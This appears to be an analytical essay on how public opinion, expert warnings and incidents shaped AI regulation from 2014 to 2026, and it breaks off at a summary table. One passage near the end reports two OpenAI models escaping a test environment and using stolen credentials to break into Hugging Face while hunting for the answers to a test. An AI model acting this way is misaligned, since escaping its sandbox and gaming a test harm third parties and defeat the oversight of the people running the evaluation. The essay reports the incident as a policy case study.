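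The December survey took place a few weeks at most after ChatGPT's release, and concern was almost the same as in 2021. The release alone had therefore not yet alarmed the public, though many people had hardly heard of ChatGPT and the boom in news coverage had not started. By the next survey, Americans had seen the new search chatbots, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's interviews and the extinction statement. Pew's figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the 14-point rise in concern.

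Pew's question is also about daily life, not policy. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey covers attitudes to something like a pause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a supplement to it, in which 1,099 American adults answered questions between May and July 2023 about slowing AI development and banning certain advanced forms of it. Those questions are much closer to what the researchers had asked for, but a single round after the warnings can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

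### Two weekly series

Weekly data can separate events that a yearly poll combines. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets by topic and counted them by week until November 2023. Articles about companies and their products peaked in the weeks beginning 12 and 19 February, just after the Bard and Bing announcements of 6 and 7 February. Articles about regulation and security surged in the week beginning 7 May.

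That surge came more than a week before Altman told the Senate he wanted licences and three weeks before the extinction statement, so neither can have caused it. Regulation was already a major subject in the news when the statement appeared. The pause letter is a possible but unlikely cause, since it came out about six weeks before the surge.

Xian and colleagues suggest that the May peak reflects a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May. They don't discuss Hinton, whose departure from Google became public on 1 May. The February peak came about a week after the announcements behind it, and a similar delay in May would fit either event. Even weekly figures are too coarse to separate the most prominent scientist's warning from the government's most visible response three days later.

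The study has other limitations. The researchers searched for the names of language models, so they would have missed an article about Hinton that named no model. Their regulation category includes ordinary stories about phishing and cybersecurity. Thousands of the items in the collection are corporate press releases, which are weak evidence of what journalists thought was important.

The nearest equivalent for public opinion is a series of weekly surveys that Jones ran from 2020 on whether Americans supported developing AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports that average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale in 82 weeks. Jones published his last update on 29 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In April 2024 he began again with an automated survey of 11 people a day, and average support was about one point above neutral on a scale from −3 to +3.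 The wording and the source of respondents had changed, so the two series can't be combined to measure how opinion changed in between. But a year after the pause letter, Americans on average still mildly favoured developing AI further, even though Pew had found most of them more concerned than excited about its use.

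## Experiments on whether warnings change people's views

Weekly news counts could not separate the effects of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the White House meeting three days later, because the whole country was exposed to both. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who reads a warning. For example, a researcher could recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin for each, giving a warning about AI to those who get heads and nothing to the rest. About the same share of each group will have used ChatGPT, watched Hinton on television or grown frustrated with Facebook, so a large gap between the groups' answers would have to come from the warning or from chance. With about 1,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points.

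A cheaper method is to question the same people before and after they read something. But they can often guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and without a comparison group, the researcher can't tell how much their answers would have changed anyway.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest set of experiments on extinction warnings, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three randomised studies took place between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New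 York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
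| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

An asterisk marks a result that stays statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if the headlines had no effect.

Reading five headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the question, the June effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the correction. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

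The May figure of −0.42 is the only sign that talk of extinction made present harms seem less serious, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The result did not recur in a larger sample in June. The June figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop in concern is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### Support for a pause and for a regulator

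In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of the dangers of AI, surveyed Americans about a pause. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* describes the surveys, in which people answered questions before and after seeing one of seven real news items, with 50 people for each item. On average, the share who wanted AI labs to pause for six months rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the labs refused rose from 22 to 35 per cent. The most persuasive items were a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a CNBC item with Gary Marcus, both arguing for the pause. After each of them, 54 per cent wanted the labs to pause.

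Everyone saw a news item, so there was no control group. Some of the 15-point rise may come from people who worked out what the Observatory wanted. Results for single items are also very rough, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The Existential Risk Observatory had used the same design in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, with 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, according to the Observatory's *Paper summary*. In the April round, at least 80 per cent of participants knew of ChatGPT, and the Observatory recorded rises of 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. Before ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) had found that people who read a "Pandora's box" description of AI supported it less than people who read about "social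 progress".

So familiarity with ChatGPT does not seem to have made people much easier to persuade once they were reading. This is a reason to doubt that warnings have almost no effect unless people can try a product. But the participants had agreed to read whatever the Observatory gave them. Most people in 2022 would never have seen such articles in ordinary life, and ChatGPT may have mattered mainly by leading editors to publish them and readers to open them.

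Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a randomised experiment on policy views from a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent, and it increased support for a six-month pause the most.

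All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. That proposal is about as close as these experiments come to licensing. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more confident that regulation would work, though the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Johanna advises caution because the dissertation tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so another feature of the text could explain the result.

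If the finding holds, a warning builds more support for regulation when it comes with a believable remedy. The extinction statement proposed no remedy, though Sam Altman had given the Senate both a warning and a remedy two weeks earlier.

### Willingness to act

Politicians have more reason to respond to voters who act on their opinions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both opinion and action in a randomised experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either a statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and jobs or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

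However, the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two lowered willingness by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 per cent signed one on the petition website. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have been slow to campaign on the issue.

It seems even harder to mobilise people with warnings about extinction than with warnings about work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant completed 15 rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Jobs ranked first, children second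 and existential risk last, though existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changed people's minds. If four messages made people 10, 9, 8 and 7 points more willing to write to their representative, the fourth would rank last even though it was effective. Opinion in late 2025 also followed news reports, not yet published in May 2023, of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

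Even so, the ranking makes it less likely that the warnings roused voters in 2023, who then pushed governments to deal with catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want a mass movement for AI safeguards, complain that three years of prominent warnings have not produced one. They also cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy. If the warnings influenced governments in 2023, they probably did so more directly than through voters.

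### Newcomers and experts

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a 13-minute talk that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed the argument and objections to it with Soares for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

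| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is a weak measure of persuasion because it had no control group, one of the investigators was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with the extinction statement. The change in the expert row comes from two people changing their minds.

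The difference between newcomers and well-informed people is more useful because all the groups began with similar estimates. If newcomers generally change their views more, experiments from 2024 onwards understate the effect the same warnings had in spring 2023, when far fewer people had heard the argument. Many officials were newcomers too. Hatz and colleagues found that 52 per cent of US local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

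### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Scientists and company chiefs signed the extinction statement together, so an experiment that varied the messenger could help to show how much each group influenced people's views. In the Observatory's surveys, an item from *The Economist* made 52 per cent of viewers more aware of AI as a cause of extinction, compared with about 30 per cent for items from Fox News, which participants trusted much less. But the outlets carried different stories, which could be the reason for the difference.

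Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly vary both the message and its source in a survey of Americans. The messages cover racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. Zhang (2026), in *Data for*, reports an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that compares scientists, governments, AI companies and three other sources, but it measures trust in AI and in science, not support for a policy. Neither study compares a scientist and a chief executive giving the same warning about extinction.

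Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for experiments, and their findings about scientists are mixed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), university AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one adult in five trusted nobody. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

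### The distraction argument

Critics of the 2023 warnings often said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial that June, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, objected to "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps:

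1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing present harms.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing present harms.

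Hoes and Gilardi tested a simpler idea that often accompanies the argument, that people have a limited supply of worry and so worry less about bias or job losses after reading about extinction. Their results count against this idea, but they did not test any of the four effects. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the results as proof that the distraction claim is false. They don't prove that, because a government could neglect present harms while the public worried about them as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

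Swoboda and colleagues reject the argument for other reasons. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment than talk of extinction, and that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries. They also point out that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but what the order and bills covered is easy to check.

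These experiments are better evidence about American law than about British priorities. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a government can prioritise both. In Britain, catastrophic risk became the main subject of the summit, and the testing institute later dropped bias from its work. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether Britain would have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

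### An experiment on legislators

Officials rarely take part in experiments, but *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one with about 7,300 American state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send each legislator one of six emails about AI, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control email only described the think tank. They then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

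The stories increased engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. For example, if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. In both parties, stories about ethics worked as well as stories about economic competition. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond.

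This is good evidence that outsiders can get legislators' attention for AI, as they did here a year before ChatGPT. But a legislator who clicks may not vote any differently. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, describes the recipients as legislative offices, so some of the clicks may have come from staff. None of the stories Schiff and Schiff describe was about extinction, and an email from a think tank is much less impressive than a Turing Award winner testifying in person.

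The experiments on the public resemble the decisions of 2023 even less. Most measured opinions within minutes of a single message, whereas Senator Blumenthal heard from witnesses, constituents and colleagues for months before he proposed licences. No experiment can show what he would have proposed if he had never heard the scientists. Average effects also reveal little about the few people who make the decisions. A warning could persuade a million voters without persuading any minister. One that persuaded only one reader in 50 would barely register in a survey of 2,000 people, but it could have changed British policy if Rishi Sunak was among those persuaded.

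## Comparisons with other years and other countries

In some other years and countries, either ChatGPT or the researchers' warnings were missing or weak. Comparing those cases with 2023 uses what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, in which an investigator finds two cases that are alike except for one suspected cause and attributes any difference in outcome to that cause. Governments always differ in more than one respect, so comparing them can rule out some simple explanations of 2023 but can't measure how much each cause contributed.

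### Warnings before ChatGPT, 2014 to 2019

Well-known people were warning about extinction from AI eight years before ChatGPT. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that almost any goal would give a machine much cleverer than people a reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, so a careless choice of goal could be fatal. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

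In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that eventually gathered more than 8,000 signatures. The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

Governments did much less. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered superintelligent AI and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". The same month, a House of Commons committee decided that it was too soon for sector-wide rules and recommended a standing commission to study AI. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. The closest any state came to responding was in 2018, when California's legislature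 passed a non-binding resolution endorsing a list of principles from a Future of Life Institute conference.

Britain offers a closer comparison with 2023. In September 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and invited other leaders to a technology summit in London the following year. The pandemic intervened, and a smaller technology forum in late 2021 did not deal with catastrophic risk. Four years after Johnson's speech, Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative prime minister, held a summit in England on almost exactly that risk. Both men wanted a global role for Britain after Brexit, but by 2023 ChatGPT had been released, and leading AI scientists and company chiefs had said publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

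The earlier warnings were vaguer than those of 2023, and the 2015 letter neither mentioned extinction nor asked for regulation. It did have expert support, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis all signed it. In 2015, though, the more alarming warnings mostly appeared in documents that AI experts had not written or signed. An official could dismiss talk of extinction by saying that Hawking was a physicist and Bostrom a philosopher, and that the people who built AI had only asked for research money. Russell was an exception, but one exception is easy to ignore. This argument no longer worked after the extinction statement of May 2023.

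The years before ChatGPT therefore lacked both ChatGPT and warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and the comparison with 2023 can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that warnings about extinction from other famous people were not enough to move governments. Whether Hinton and Bengio could have moved them without ChatGPT is unknown. Bengio, at least, would probably not have tried, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind.

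### Italy, China, the G7 and the European Parliament

Several governments responded to generative AI in 2023 with little or no reference to extinction. Their rules are the best available guide to what regulation might have followed ChatGPT's release if the researchers had not warned about that risk.

Italy acted first among Western countries. On 30 March 2023, the day after Fortune reported on the pause letter, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, had not told people about the collection, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of one's data and an age check, and restored the service on 28 April. The ban is almost no evidence about the Overton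 window, because the authority was applying an EU data protection law in force since 2018 and no politician had to decide that the idea was respectable. It shows that an official could take ChatGPT off the market within four months of its release for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

China had begun even earlier. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its regulators finished rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In April 2023 they published draft rules on generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Under the final version, providers must keep out content that threatens state power or conflicts with "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained training data, try to prevent discrimination, and label what their systems generate. It was milder than the draft and exempted systems that companies don't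 offer to the public.

China's rules on generative AI also contain something close to licensing. A company whose public service could influence opinion has to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for approval, and Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public only at the end of August, when the first approvals came through. A form of licensing therefore appeared in 2023 in a country where Western researchers' letters had little political weight. But its purpose was to control what chatbots told the public, and it applied to services based on their potential influence on opinion, whereas Sam Altman had suggested a threshold based on capability or compute.

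The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started its Hiroshima process on generative AI at a summit in Japan in May 2023, ten days before the extinction statement. The topics included copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. On 30 October the leaders published a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should test for biological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. This list closely follows the pledges that American companies had made to the White House in July. The G7's focus had moved from issues such as copyright to catastrophic risks, but probably through the influence of Washington and the companies, so this is not a separate case of governments listening to scientists.

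The EU had begun its process two years earlier, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By the end of that year officials were arguing about general-purpose AI, partly because the Future of Life Institute had lobbied them to include it. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28. The amendments would require developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database, but they did not propose licences. Developers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

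The pause letter had some effect in the EU. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading the work on the AI Act, published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist passages but shared some of its concerns, promised rules designed for foundation models, and asked President Biden and the head of the Commission to call a global summit on very powerful AI. This is one of the few cases where legislators responded to a warning by name and in writing. However, the Council had covered general-purpose AI in its December 2022 position, so the letter probably added urgency to work already under way. The EU added its numerical threshold only in the final negotiations.

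These cases suggest that ChatGPT would have led to new rules in 2023 even without warnings of extinction, and that most of those rules would have dealt with privacy, illegal content, copyright and labels. Outside China, the regulators who worked mainly on those problems did not propose licences, and their rules included nothing like a summit on catastrophic risk. This fits the evidence from Britain, where the warnings seem to have changed what the government worked on more than how much it did.

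### Warnings in 2024 and 2025

Support for strong rules did not keep growing after 2023, even though the products improved, hundreds of millions of people used them, and researchers kept issuing warnings. This suggests that warnings and ChatGPT together were not enough to produce such rules.

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The bill did not require a licence, but it would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, LeCun, technology investors and several Democratic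 members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Nine days later Hinton, the best-known advocate for the policy, won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, which added to his authority.

Shortly afterwards, Leicht looked for reasons in the advocates' own choices. They had asked for rules on capabilities that did not exist yet, so companies would bear the costs immediately while the public saw no visible benefit. To justify such rules, they needed vivid scenarios. Policy organisations usually hedged these carefully, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and news reports. Some decision-makers came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent danger than the evidence supported, and advocates lost credibility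 when studies found limited risk from the models available at the time. The campaign also created an opposition that had identified its members and best arguments by the time of the next bill.

Leicht concluded that advocates should have focused on building safety institutes and waited for more tangible dangers before asking for binding law. He accepted that this advice fails if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Advocates who expected that would have been right to seek binding law while they had their only chance.

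At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Less than two weeks earlier, Bengio's international group of experts had published its full scientific report on the dangers of AI. By then President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that competed with the best American ones. DeepSeek's release made rules look riskier to anyone worried about losing a race.

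The largest warning so far came on 22 October 2025, when more than 800 public figures released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They called for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right. The coalition was broader than the one behind the 2023 pause letter, and it set no end date for the prohibition, whereas the letter's signatories had asked for a six-month pause. No government adopted the prohibition, and in December Trump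 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Overton window for AI policy narrowed most in the US executive branch and in international diplomacy, where it had widened most in 2023, but it did not narrow everywhere. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill, and California and New York passed milder laws on frontier models that year.

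These two years are strong evidence that ChatGPT and expert warnings were not sufficient for federal action. Either a third condition, such as a sympathetic president or a disorganised opposition, was present in 2023 and then disappeared, or the novelty had worn off. The warnings may still have been necessary, and may have prompted action in 2023 because other conditions favoured it.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

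On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that nobody had noticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, eight weeks after the disclosure, whereas Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI eleven months after ChatGPT came out.

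WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, based largely on two unnamed officials, links the order to concern inside the administration that hackers could use Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to attack critical infrastructure. The version that Trump abandoned in May would have had companies give the government access 90 days in advance, which the companies and David Sacks considered too burdensome. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then worked with the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director to revive it with a limit of 30 days. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the White House that their models were only getting more powerful and that the administration could not put off an order forever.

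Trump's order is almost entirely about hacking. The National Security Agency identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, and developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a group that developers and officials choose together. (WIRED describes this slightly differently, as 30 days before public release.) Other parts deal with defence, including a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and better access to security tools for rural hospitals and community banks. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of human control, discrimination or workers, all of which Biden's order covered.

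The text on licensing is narrower than some reports suggested. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for licences, but the clause does not stop them from using another law, and they soon did something similar to licensing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late July Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A company that can't release a model until officials are satisfied is in much the same position as a licence applicant, except that a licensing law would normally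 set out the test.

This case weakens two common explanations of 2023, that governments acted because the public had tried the product and because of an open letter. Mythos was unreleased, and the order came before the year's big open letter. A president hostile to AI regulation acted because a model had a specific, demonstrated ability to cause harm. Leicht's advice to wait for tangible dangers looks better in hindsight, but his hope that the safety institutes would lead the next round came only partly true. The order gives the main decision to the National Security Agency, and the US institute's parent agency is only one of many bodies to consult.

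Warnings mattered as well as capability. Officials learned about Mythos because Anthropic, which had built the model, warned them and the public about a specific and serious capability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the order was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on 10 June he argued for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians' slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

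### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's proposals

The calls to slow AI development grew louder after the order, and most of them now came from inside the companies.

| Date in 2026 | Capability or incident | Warning or proposal | Government act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses Mythos's hacking abilities | | |
| 2 June | | | Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
| 4 June | Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of its code | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause | |
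| June and July | | Amodei asks for mandatory testing | Officials restrict Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked outside companies | | |
| 28 July | | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| 29 September | | | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| November | | Amodei outlines legislation | |

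In the July incident, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Nolan reports that Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its training.

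A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that they sought this support because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

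Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, and both would prefer that. Each still does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so neither slows. An outside authority that can check on them and bind them to the same rules changes these incentives.

The 2026 letter differs from the 2023 pause letter in who wrote and signed it. None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the earlier letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the 2026 one, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had opposed licensing in June 2023, also signed. This makes it even harder than in 2023 to separate the scientists' warning from company lobbying.

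The main idea of the employees' statement was older than the Hugging Face breach, although the dates make the statement look like a response to it. Nolan reports that Anthropic argued in June that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace" AI that speeds up its own development. The employees used almost the same phrase. The breach better explains why so many people signed than what they asked for.

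On 4 September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI also urged companies to coordinate a slower pace, calling the models' behaviour a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

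On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown himself. Altman supported it the same day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, and Musk agreed too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

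1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

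Amodei also thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is against a pause as the remedy, and he had signed the extinction statement that same spring. A defender of the letter could answer that its signatories also asked for regulators, audits and tracking of compute, all of which take years to set up and would have been useful by 2026.

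Critics questioned whether companies should set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

Trump responded with an agreement that had no legal force, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board of directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility,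 while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Biden had imposed a reporting requirement within 101 days of the voluntary pledges of July 2023. By early December 2026, Trump's accord had led to no binding federal duty, though members of Congress had proposed several bills.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticized him for asserting without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

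Events in 2026 seem to have followed much the same sequence as in 2023, with incidents in place of product launches. A new capability or an accident alarmed people in the companies, who then asked governments for rules. The government's June order came before the public appeals, so they can't explain it. That order was more specific than the government's response in September, which came after the appeals. In September the heads of three leading companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, a far stronger position than any of them had taken in 2023, but the government still responded with voluntary measures.

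### The cases side by side

| Case | What officials had seen | Warnings of catastrophe | Main result | Licensing |
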